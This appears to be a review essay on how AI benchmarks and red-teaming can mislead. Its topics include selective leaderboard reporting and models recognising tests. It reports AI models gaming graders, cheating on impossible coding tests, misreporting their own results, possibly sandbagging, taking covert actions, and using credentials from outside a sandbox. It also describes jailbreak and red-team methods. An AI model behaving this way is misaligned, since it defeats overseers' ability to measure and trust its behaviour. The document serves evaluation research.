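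In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, and calculated how closely the model rankings agreed within and between groups. Rankings from safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly. Either some of these benchmarks are poor tests, or their designers mean different things by the same word. Either way, a buyer can't substitute one "refusal" score for another.

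Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Scores on knowledge tests often agreed as closely with scores on reasoning tests as with scores on other knowledge tests. Desai and colleagues suggest that these tests may not measure distinct abilities. But the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models tend to be better at most things, so differences in size could produce this agreement even if the abilities are distinct. Similarly, among children of different ages, taller children tend to have larger vocabularies because both height and vocabulary increase with age. Comparing models of similar overall strength would better test whether the abilities are distinct.

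BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups, is often the only bias test whose results companies publish with a new model. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, so readers of companies' safety reports may learn little about bias.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that "safety" is more than one property. A single underlying ability explained 47 percent of the variation between models, and three abilities explained 77 percent. Averaging the eight scores would hide that a model is strong on one ability and weak on another.

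The choice of scoring rule can determine whether a safety score tracks capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of agents at work are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

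F1 = (2 × 0.527) / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.690.

This beats five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. F1 also closely followed general knowledge as measured by MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.76 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). The share of safe records that a model correctly called safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. Whether R-Judge "tracks capability" therefore depends on which metric a developer reports.

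Models' safety rankings also differed between the agent benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B came first of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4 percent of the safe records as safe. AgentHarm's score doesn't separate refusing a task from attempting it and failing, so a weak agent can look safe. However, Wang and colleagues found good agreement (0.72) between AgentHarm and a separate test of harmful requests, after adjusting for general knowledge. This supports using AgentHarm to measure compliance with harmful requests, but not as a general safety score.

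Small samples make such patterns easy to misread. The researchers saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm when they compared seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 when they compared 18.

### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

The best direct evidence on predictive validity comes from coding, where researchers can ask the people who decide whether to accept the work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code). Most of the repairs had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

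Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 percent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent approval would get an adjusted rate of 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that pass the tests.

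With only 47 human repairs, the 68 percent is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and METR's margin of error for the gap doesn't include this uncertainty. METR's published averages imply that the gap would still be about 16 points if the true figure were 55 percent, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exact baseline.

The maintainers had several reasons for rejecting code that had passed the tests. Some repairs were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the reported problem. The tests were too weak to catch the repairs that left the problem unfixed, and they never checked for wordiness or adherence to conventions, which maintainers also care about.

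The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, so the study doesn't show that models can't write acceptable code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant when METR looked only at models that were the best available at their release.

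This gap may help explain why an earlier METR study found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI in early 2025, even though the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Newer tests such as FrontierCode 2.0 are meant to close the gap by grading whether a maintainer would merge the model's change.

### Why the best of many equal variants scores too high

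A score can also mislead because of how a developer chose it. Suppose a company tests several variants of a model that are all equally good, with a true rating of 1,200. Luck moves each measured rating up or down by 10 points with equal probability. One variant scores 1,200 on average. With two variants, the higher rating is 1,210 unless both are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time:

0.75 × 1,210 + 0.25 × 1,190 = 1,205.

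With five variants, all five score too low by chance only once in 32 times. The best rating averages about 1,209, so the company gains 9 points without improving anything.

Real measurement errors vary in size and roughly follow a bell curve. If variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score exceeds their true score by an average of 0.56 standard errors with two variants, 1.54 with ten, 2.00 with 27 and 2.25 with 50.

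The same effect appears when many companies each enter one model and readers look at the winner. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, where two models shared the lead at 79.2 percent. They estimate that luck accounts for 0.9 points of that score. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping the questions private would not remove this luck, because it comes from which problems the benchmark happens to include. Correcting for it matters only to readers who want to know how a model would do on similar problems, beyond the 500 in the benchmark.

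Variants of one model usually succeed and fail on many of the same questions, which limits how much a developer can gain by choosing the best scorer. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates that 27 related variants may offer as many chances of a lucky high score as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried, so the paper also calculates how many would make a published lead statistically insignificant. One lead on the Open LLM Leaderboard would not be significant if the company had tried three or more. Of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models, 391 were too small to be significant even without accounting for hidden variants.

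### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between two unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that providers commonly tested private variants of their models there and chose among them. The study examined 2 million votes involving 243 models from 42 providers. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Providers did not have to publish the scores of variants they withdrew.

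To see how much luck could contribute, the team entered two identical copies of a model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to the arena's data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) together received 29.7 percent. Training on more arena data raised one model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The site had also quietly stopped showing 205 models to voters, although it listed only 47 as retired. Several team members work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

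Arena, which runs the site, disputed many of these points. It said that any provider could test private variants and that it had published its testing policy in March 2024. It also noted that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with a model as judge, so the training result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Finally, it said the ratings of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher of two such ratings benefits from this kind of error.

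The largest disagreement was over the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These figures can't come from the same assumptions, since more variants should produce a larger gain. Arena objects in its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation depends on an arbitrary choice of how widely the variants' ratings spread. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

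The figures for equal variants help explain the difference. If the best of 50 equal variants gains 11 points, each rating has a standard error of about 5 points. The identical copies had standard errors of about 11 points, and with errors that large, the best of 27 equal variants would gain about 21 points by luck. Gains of 50 or 100 points would require variants that really differ in how much voters like them. Arena argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

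This defence works only if the company releases the variant that earned the rating, and if voters like what the reader cares about. Llama 4 met neither condition. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the publicly available version. Willison, a software developer and blogger, criticised Arena's first response to the paper for ignoring the point about choosing the best of many private scores.

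According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 18, 2025, a model tested anonymously before its release has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. The new votes remove the luck from a rating because they played no role in choosing the variant. The policy that Arena (2026) published in April still lets providers test multiple variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and for every score to be published.

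Developers can also choose the conditions of a test. Arena lets a provider set the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Its changelog lists Claude Opus 5 at both "high" and "max" effort, and GPT-5.4 at two effort levels inside OpenAI's own coding software. The effort setting controls how much work the model puts into an answer. More effort can genuinely improve performance, but customers who pay for a cheaper setting should not expect the top score. Separate entries show the difference. If a company publishes only the score from its best combination of prompt and effort, readers cannot tell how much of that score they would get with their own settings.

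## Models that recognise a test or exploit its grader

A published score can mislead because of the variant or settings a developer chose, but also because of what the model does during the test. A model can recognise that it is being tested, change its behaviour because of that, or satisfy the grader without doing the task. Each of these takes different evidence to establish.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It distorts a score only if the model also behaves better or worse in tests than in real use. Grader exploitation, often called reward hacking, means getting a good score without doing the task, for instance by copying a solution or altering the test. A model can do this without recognising that it is being tested, since there are shortcuts in real work too.

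| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The model can recognise a test | It sorts a mixture of test and real transcripts better than chance | A single remark that this may be a test |
| The model behaves differently because of the test | Its behaviour changes when researchers change only the signs of a test | It recognises tests often |
| The model earned its score without doing the task | It passes a task that no honest solution can pass, or does much worse on a hidden second check | An unusually high score |

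### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise tests, using a mix of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. Twelve models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it served a practical purpose or assessed a model. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

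The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. It ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. In an earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025), which used 1,000 transcripts and nine models, the best value was 0.83.

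The choice of real transcripts affects these figures. Every model rated real sessions with Claude as more natural than sessions with GPT or Gemini models. Li and colleagues attribute about 11 percent of the variation in scores to which model wrote the replies, enough to change the ranking of the models being tested.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues got a starker result with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They compared standard tests with real ChatGPT conversations and with replays, in which GPT-5.2 wrote a new reply to a real conversation. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 labelled each transcript as a test or real use. Monitoring models also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone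 grades or oversees the work.

| Transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning included metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for covert pursuit of hidden goals | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
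| AIME mathematics problems | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

When asked, GPT-5.2 recognised almost every AIME transcript as a test, but it rarely mentioned grading in its reasoning on those problems. A model can evidently be able to recognise a test without doing so unprompted. The labels depended largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named `solution.py`. That may explain why GPT-5.2 did much better here than the models in EvalDetectBench, where many of the real transcripts were coding sessions that resemble tests.

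A model that behaved well only in conversations it would label a "test" could pass nearly all of these tests and still misbehave in about 95 percent of real conversations. Both American and Chinese models have shown the ability to recognise tests. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What happens when the signs of a test change

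In 2025 OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research tried to train models not to take covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions in o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But after the training, the models' reasoning mentioned tests more explicitly. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, removing those mentions increased covert actions, while adding mentions reduced them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

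A smaller experiment suggests that newer models react more strongly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one task and one added line, which peralice picked as the most "telling" of the changes in an earlier post. The line also told the model that its behaviour was under study, so the drop may reflect the test's stated purpose as much as the fact that it was a test.

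Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study that compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar cases from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. It also reports that models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the test's purpose, but only 22.8 percent when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious planted instructions. In those cases, they may have taken the warning itself for a planted instruction.

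The researchers could match test and real cases only roughly. The models' guesses were also not random, so harder cases may have prompted more wrong guesses. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so a test like this one can help a developer choose between two models even if it gives the wrong failure rate for both. The developer can't correct that rate with a standard adjustment, because test awareness raised scores in one experiment and probably lowered them in another.

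### Rates in the system cards of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports on the tests and risks of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. Early in the main phase of training on graded tasks, the model's reasoning mentioned a grader in most of the long coding tasks, even though the instructions had not. In training tasks about alignment and general good conduct, the rate was around 5 percent by the end. Anthropic considers awareness of a grader more worrying in those tasks, but does not think that most of the flagged reasoning led to grader exploitation.

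Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both models voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic also looks for signs that a model suspects a test without saying so. An investigator examines the model's internal activity during simulated scenarios, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the idea of a test to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts reached that threshold for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.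 cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is serious because the same 43 percent could accompany a large distortion of the results or a trivial one.

Another result from November comes from more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computer environment. A model could solve most of them only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 is also unusually quick to suspect a test, so some of this restraint may not carry over to real use.

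Awareness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in only 3.3 percent of scenarios, yet its internal awareness rate was almost the same as Mythos 5.1's. The awareness rates come from other scenarios, so this comparison is indirect. Anthropic could test the explanation by rerunning the sandbox scenarios with weaker signs of a test.

### Deliberately poor performance

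A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises the reasons Anthropic considers in its 2026 risk report. A person could instruct the model to hide a dangerous ability, or the model could lower its own score to improve its chances of release or face less monitoring.

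A low score alone doesn't prove sandbagging, because it can have innocent causes. Better evidence would come from asking the model the same questions while varying the stated consequences of a high score. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of chemistry questions correctly, but only 50 percent when the instructions say that a high score will delay its release. The model clearly has the ability to do better, and the stated consequence has changed how much of that ability it uses.

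Anthropic automatically monitored its own use of Fable 5.1 and found no sandbagging. But such monitoring can find only sandbagging that leaves a recognisable trace, and according to the risk report, models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

### Passing a test without doing the task

Grader exploitation is easiest to prove when a task has no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the automated tests of existing coding tasks. Some versions change one expected result to conflict with the written description, and others add a check that contradicts an existing one. No correct program can pass, so every pass counts as cheating. Leading models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more often.

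Impossible tasks can themselves be faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards misbehaviour, uses ImpossibleBench with its strictest instructions, which tell the model to report contradictory tests and leave them unchanged. The researchers dropped 120 of the 696 altered SWE-bench tasks because the alteration had broken the test file. A model can hardly pass a test file that does not run, so keeping these tasks would probably have made cheating look rarer.

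Agents also cheat when an honest solution exists. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and gave the tasks to seven leading agents. Judges classed 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking. Instructions that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted work they had recognised as invalid, so misunderstanding cannot explain all of it. The tasks used artificial data and three kinds of shortcut. The rate applies to tasks where a shortcut is available and does not measure how often real work offers one.

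For ordinary tasks, a second grader can reveal an unearned score. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses tasks with a scorer that the agent can read and sometimes edit. A separate program that the agent can't access then recalculates the score on data the agent never had. If the visible scorer gives 95 and the hidden one gives 60, the agent may have exploited the visible scorer, or it may have tuned its work too closely to the visible data without cheating. Somebody still has to read the transcript to find out which happened.

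Anthropic's September system card distinguishes attempted cheating from successful cheating. On one large group of coding tasks in training, Mythos 5.1 cheated and received a reward for it in about 0.06 percent of episodes, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier models. Recent models tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials far more often, in roughly 20 to 28 percent of episodes on the tasks they had in common, with Mythos 5.1 at the low end. A benchmark that reports only successful cheating would miss most of these attempts.

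Training can make the problem worse. Some of Anthropic's computer-use tasks showed a login screen but gave no password, and the training rewarded models for guessing. When Anthropic later tested its production Claude models on tasks without the flaw, all of them tried to guess the login every time. Mythos 5.1 also showed reward hacking in about 15 percent of attempts on other new computer-use tasks. Anthropic found that around half of its computer-use training environments rewarded or allowed such behaviour, and removed them from future training until it could improve them.

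A model that recognises a test can use that knowledge to get an unearned score. Li and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 exploited its knowledge that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. This differs from contamination because the model gains its advantage during the test, not in training.

### Whether human testers avoid the problem

Conversations with human red-teamers may look more natural than benchmark items, but a person's probing can also reveal that it is a test. In an informal observation, Williams and colleagues noted that many of the real conversations GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from users who were casually trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. The study did not include organised red-team sessions, so it does not show how often the model would recognise them. It also does not show whether mistaking a conversation for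 a test changed the model's replies. Researchers could investigate this by mixing red-team conversations with ordinary ones on the same subjects, then removing the most obvious probing and checking whether the model behaves differently.

A model can recognise a test from its environment, no matter who writes the prompts. A person testing a shopping agent usually uses invented customers and a simulated order system, and OpenAI finds that stronger models are better at spotting synthetic data and inconsistent tool replies.

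A model's ability to recognise a red-team test matters less when the tester acts as an attacker. Real attackers also rephrase refused requests and look for weak points, so a model that grows cautious when probed will probably be cautious with them too. The problem is more serious when a tester plays an ordinary customer to find out how the model behaves unprovoked. If something in the conversation reveals the tester, the result may not apply to customers who don't give the same signal.

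### Tests built from real use

The most direct remedy is to make tests more realistic, but OpenAI warns that a setting that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Anthropic bases some of its simulated scenarios on real internal sessions. It does this sparingly because a test can become too closely tied to one situation, and because the transcripts contain an older model's responses, which a new model would not have written.

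Williams and colleagues use past conversations instead of invented scenarios. They cut off a past ChatGPT conversation after one of the user's messages and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 labelled these replays as tests about as often as it labelled real conversations that way. When a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for prompts chosen because they had caused problems before.

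Some forecasts were poor. "Calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change. Replays are also a poor way to find very rare failures.

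Agent sessions are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that may have changed. For coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' replies, then had a second model pick the real session from pairs of real and imitated ones. At first, the second model picked the imitation in 11.6 percent of pairs. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance, once the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool replies and live services. A stronger model might still detect the difference.

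Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's logs. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. A developer can also turn real incidents into tests. OpenAI did this after it had problems with a model that works on long tasks, and found that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

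### Reading transcripts and internal activity

Researchers can also read a model's reasoning to check whether it recognised a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often understood the precise purpose of alignment tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased while OpenAI was training o3 for capability, so safety tests are not the only source of such reasoning.

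A model's written reasoning gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it. Cheating can also be hard to spot in a transcript. At first, peralice thought the graders had wrongly flagged some of Fable 5.2's behaviour as cheating, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

A model's internal activity can show that it recognises a test even when the transcript does not. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to six models. At each model's best layer, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The internal activity therefore contains information that distinguishes tests from real use, but a probe cannot show that the model acts on it.

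Researchers test this by strengthening or suppressing the relevant activity inside the model, a method called steering, and checking whether its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which it did. Outsiders cannot use steering on most commercial models because it requires access to the model's internals.

Steering may also be too weak to remove the effect of a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to produce a marker when it takes a prompt for a test. Telling the model that the prompt was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment did much less, perhaps because a developer can also test a model that is already in use. Steering worked less well than these written instructions. If a model behaves the same after steering, the steering may not have changed whether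 it takes the prompt for a test.

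## How human red-teaming works and where it fails

A human red team's findings depend heavily on decisions its organisers make before testing starts. The organisers choose which harms to look for, recruit testers, decide what the testers can use and for how long, and write instructions. The testers then probe the model and record what happens. Judges decide which findings count, and the developer fixes the faults and tests again.

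### Choosing harms, testers and access

The first of eight lessons that Bullwinkel and colleagues drew from their work at Microsoft is that the choice of harms to test should start from what the system can do and where people will use it. At OpenAI, internal teams set the first priorities because they have already seen early test results, and external testers then broaden or refine the list. Ahmad and colleagues recommend asking, for each area, who could be harmed and who or what would cause the harm. OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs of power-seeking when testing GPT-4, but focused more on misleading pictures and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3.

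Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, decided with the testers which harms to look for. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a late-2024 exercise on cultural bias in four language models. In workshops beforehand, specialists from nine Asian countries named the three most pressing kinds of bias in each country. The Indian group also chose caste, which was not among the nine shared categories.

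OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). For GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 external testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages in total (*GPT-4o System Card*, 2024). Public exercises can be less selective. The red-team event in NIST's 2024 pilot was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, 2025). The organisers then picked a smaller team from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person event at a security conference.

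Testers can learn what a model is able to do if they get it before the developer adds safeguards, but their findings may not apply to the finished product. If they wait for the release, they can test it with every protection in place, but the public is already using it by then. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in four phases, the first three with an internal tool and the last with the full iPhone app. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 human and automated exercises and methods and found time limits ranging from 30 minutes to two weeks.

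Small details of the set-up can change the results of red-teaming. The second Generative Red Team event, at DEF CON in August 2024, tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a separate safety filter. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that the organisers had connected the filter more permissively than they realised. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of issuing a refusal itself. The organisers discovered this only while judging participants' reports, many of which reflected the weak connection as well as the model.

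### Instructions, probing and records

Some organisers give testers almost complete freedom. In an early exercise at Anthropic, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues told 324 US crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", suggested some topics and let them decide what counted as harmful. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on 12 models, without knowing which one they were attacking. After each message they received two replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave them two chances to catch a failure, and the researchers used the choices to train a model that scores how harmless a reply is.

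The most resistant models in that exercise wrote 16 replies each time and offered only the two that the scoring model rated least harmful. They often stayed harmless by being evasive. Among the models that Anthropic had trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, but only by the scoring model's ratings. The testers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size.

Other organisers plan each attempt in detail. *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), used software to fill in up to five parts of each instruction at random: a rule the model should break, how aggressively to push, a type of use, a topic to settle on in advance and a group of people to target. The 225 testers held 8,360 conversations, averaging about 16 turns each.

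Good records make a finding usable. OpenAI usually asks testers for the prompt and reply, the category of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for it. At DEF CON, software stored every prompt and reply, so participants could not present only the failures.

### How the DEF CON judges decided

The first Generative Red Team event, in 2023, rewarded single prompts that drew bad replies from several models. CSET describes the 2024 event as less flashy and more procedural. Its 495 participants submitted 200 reports of behaviour that they said contradicted OLMo's model card. Judges started with quick checks so they could save full reviews for the strongest reports. They sent most reports back at this first stage, most often because a participant had shown one example of a known type of failure rather than a pattern.

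Participants found this discouraging, so the judges changed the rules on the first day, offering $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then submitted many jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), and at the end of the day the judges stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer complained about both the original rule and the later restriction, but learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350, almost a third of the $7,400 the event paid out. The changes kept people working, but the number of reports of each type depends as much on the rewards as on OLMo.

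Another participant noticed that the model card seemed to approve OLMo for legal advice, and showed that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes invented facts. The organisers changed the card to rule out that use, which warned users but left OLMo able to give the same bad advice. OpenAI went further with its DALL-E system. After testers found a way past the protections against sexual images, the company strengthened them before release. A retest after such a fix should include variations on the original attack, since the developer may have blocked only the exact wording the testers reported.

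### What people notice

Human testers can notice problems that nobody asked them to look for. For example, the testers who heard GPT-4o imitate users' voices found both a fraud risk and a basic product fault. Other testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. OpenAI then tested whether the model could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could recover it. CSET points out that testing software can repeat prompts but cannot decide what kinds of failure to look for.

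Specialists can also judge answers that general testers cannot. Scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models developed protocols for biology experiments and handled laboratory safety. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) warns that as models improve, testers will need more knowledge to judge their risks.

Cultural knowledge also matters. IMDA told its testers to write like ordinary users, and they found that flattering questions were especially likely to draw out stereotypes. Asking which Chinese city is the richest, or which South Korean province has the prettiest people, led to biased answers. A bias test that contained only insults would miss these. In the STAR study, annotators from the targeted group were more likely to object to "positive" stereotypes and indirect references.

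Checking a model's final reply for forbidden words is not enough to judge some conversations, especially long ones. In some STAR conversations, the model followed the rule at first and broke it much later. Some annotators counted this as a failure, while others blamed the tester for tricking the model. At DEF CON, judges sometimes had to consider why the user wanted the information, because a refusal could be wrong if the purpose was harmless.

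### Instructions that steer the search

Testers tend to try the kinds of attack that their instructions or rewards encourage. Anthropic had trained its 2022 models partly on Python code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that used the models' ability to write programs, which the instructions had not mentioned. Anthropic staff also succeeded with attacks that asked a model to play a malevolent character, which were missing from the published data.

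Giving red-teamers open instructions does not necessarily widen their search. Weidinger and colleagues used software to sort conversations into 20 themes. The conversations came from STAR, Anthropic's exercise, an earlier DEF CON event, and real use in which users had flagged undesired behaviour. The two open-ended exercises did not cover a wider range of subjects than STAR, but clustered around different ones, such as malicious requests and personal data.

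All three exercises differed sharply from real use. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30 percent of the flagged real conversations but less than 1 percent of the red-team conversations. The comparison is imperfect because users can flag a reply for being unhelpful as well as harmful, and differences in writing style may have affected how the conversations were sorted. Even so, a developer that relied on these exercises would have learned little about the complaints users made most often.

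Feffer and colleagues used a controlled simulation to test the effect of the instructions given to testers. They took instructions from five real exercises with human testers and had a language model rewrite them to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. A model wrote 100 attacks from each set and used them on five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. They used a judge model to determine which attacks had succeeded.

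| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm described in moderate detail | 16.1% |
| Harm described specifically | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

The best level of detail for instructions depended on the type of harm. Specific instructions worked best for psychological harm, whereas broad ones worked best for physical harm and harm to autonomy, so organisers cannot simply adopt the level of detail with the highest average. The type of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for the choice of target model.

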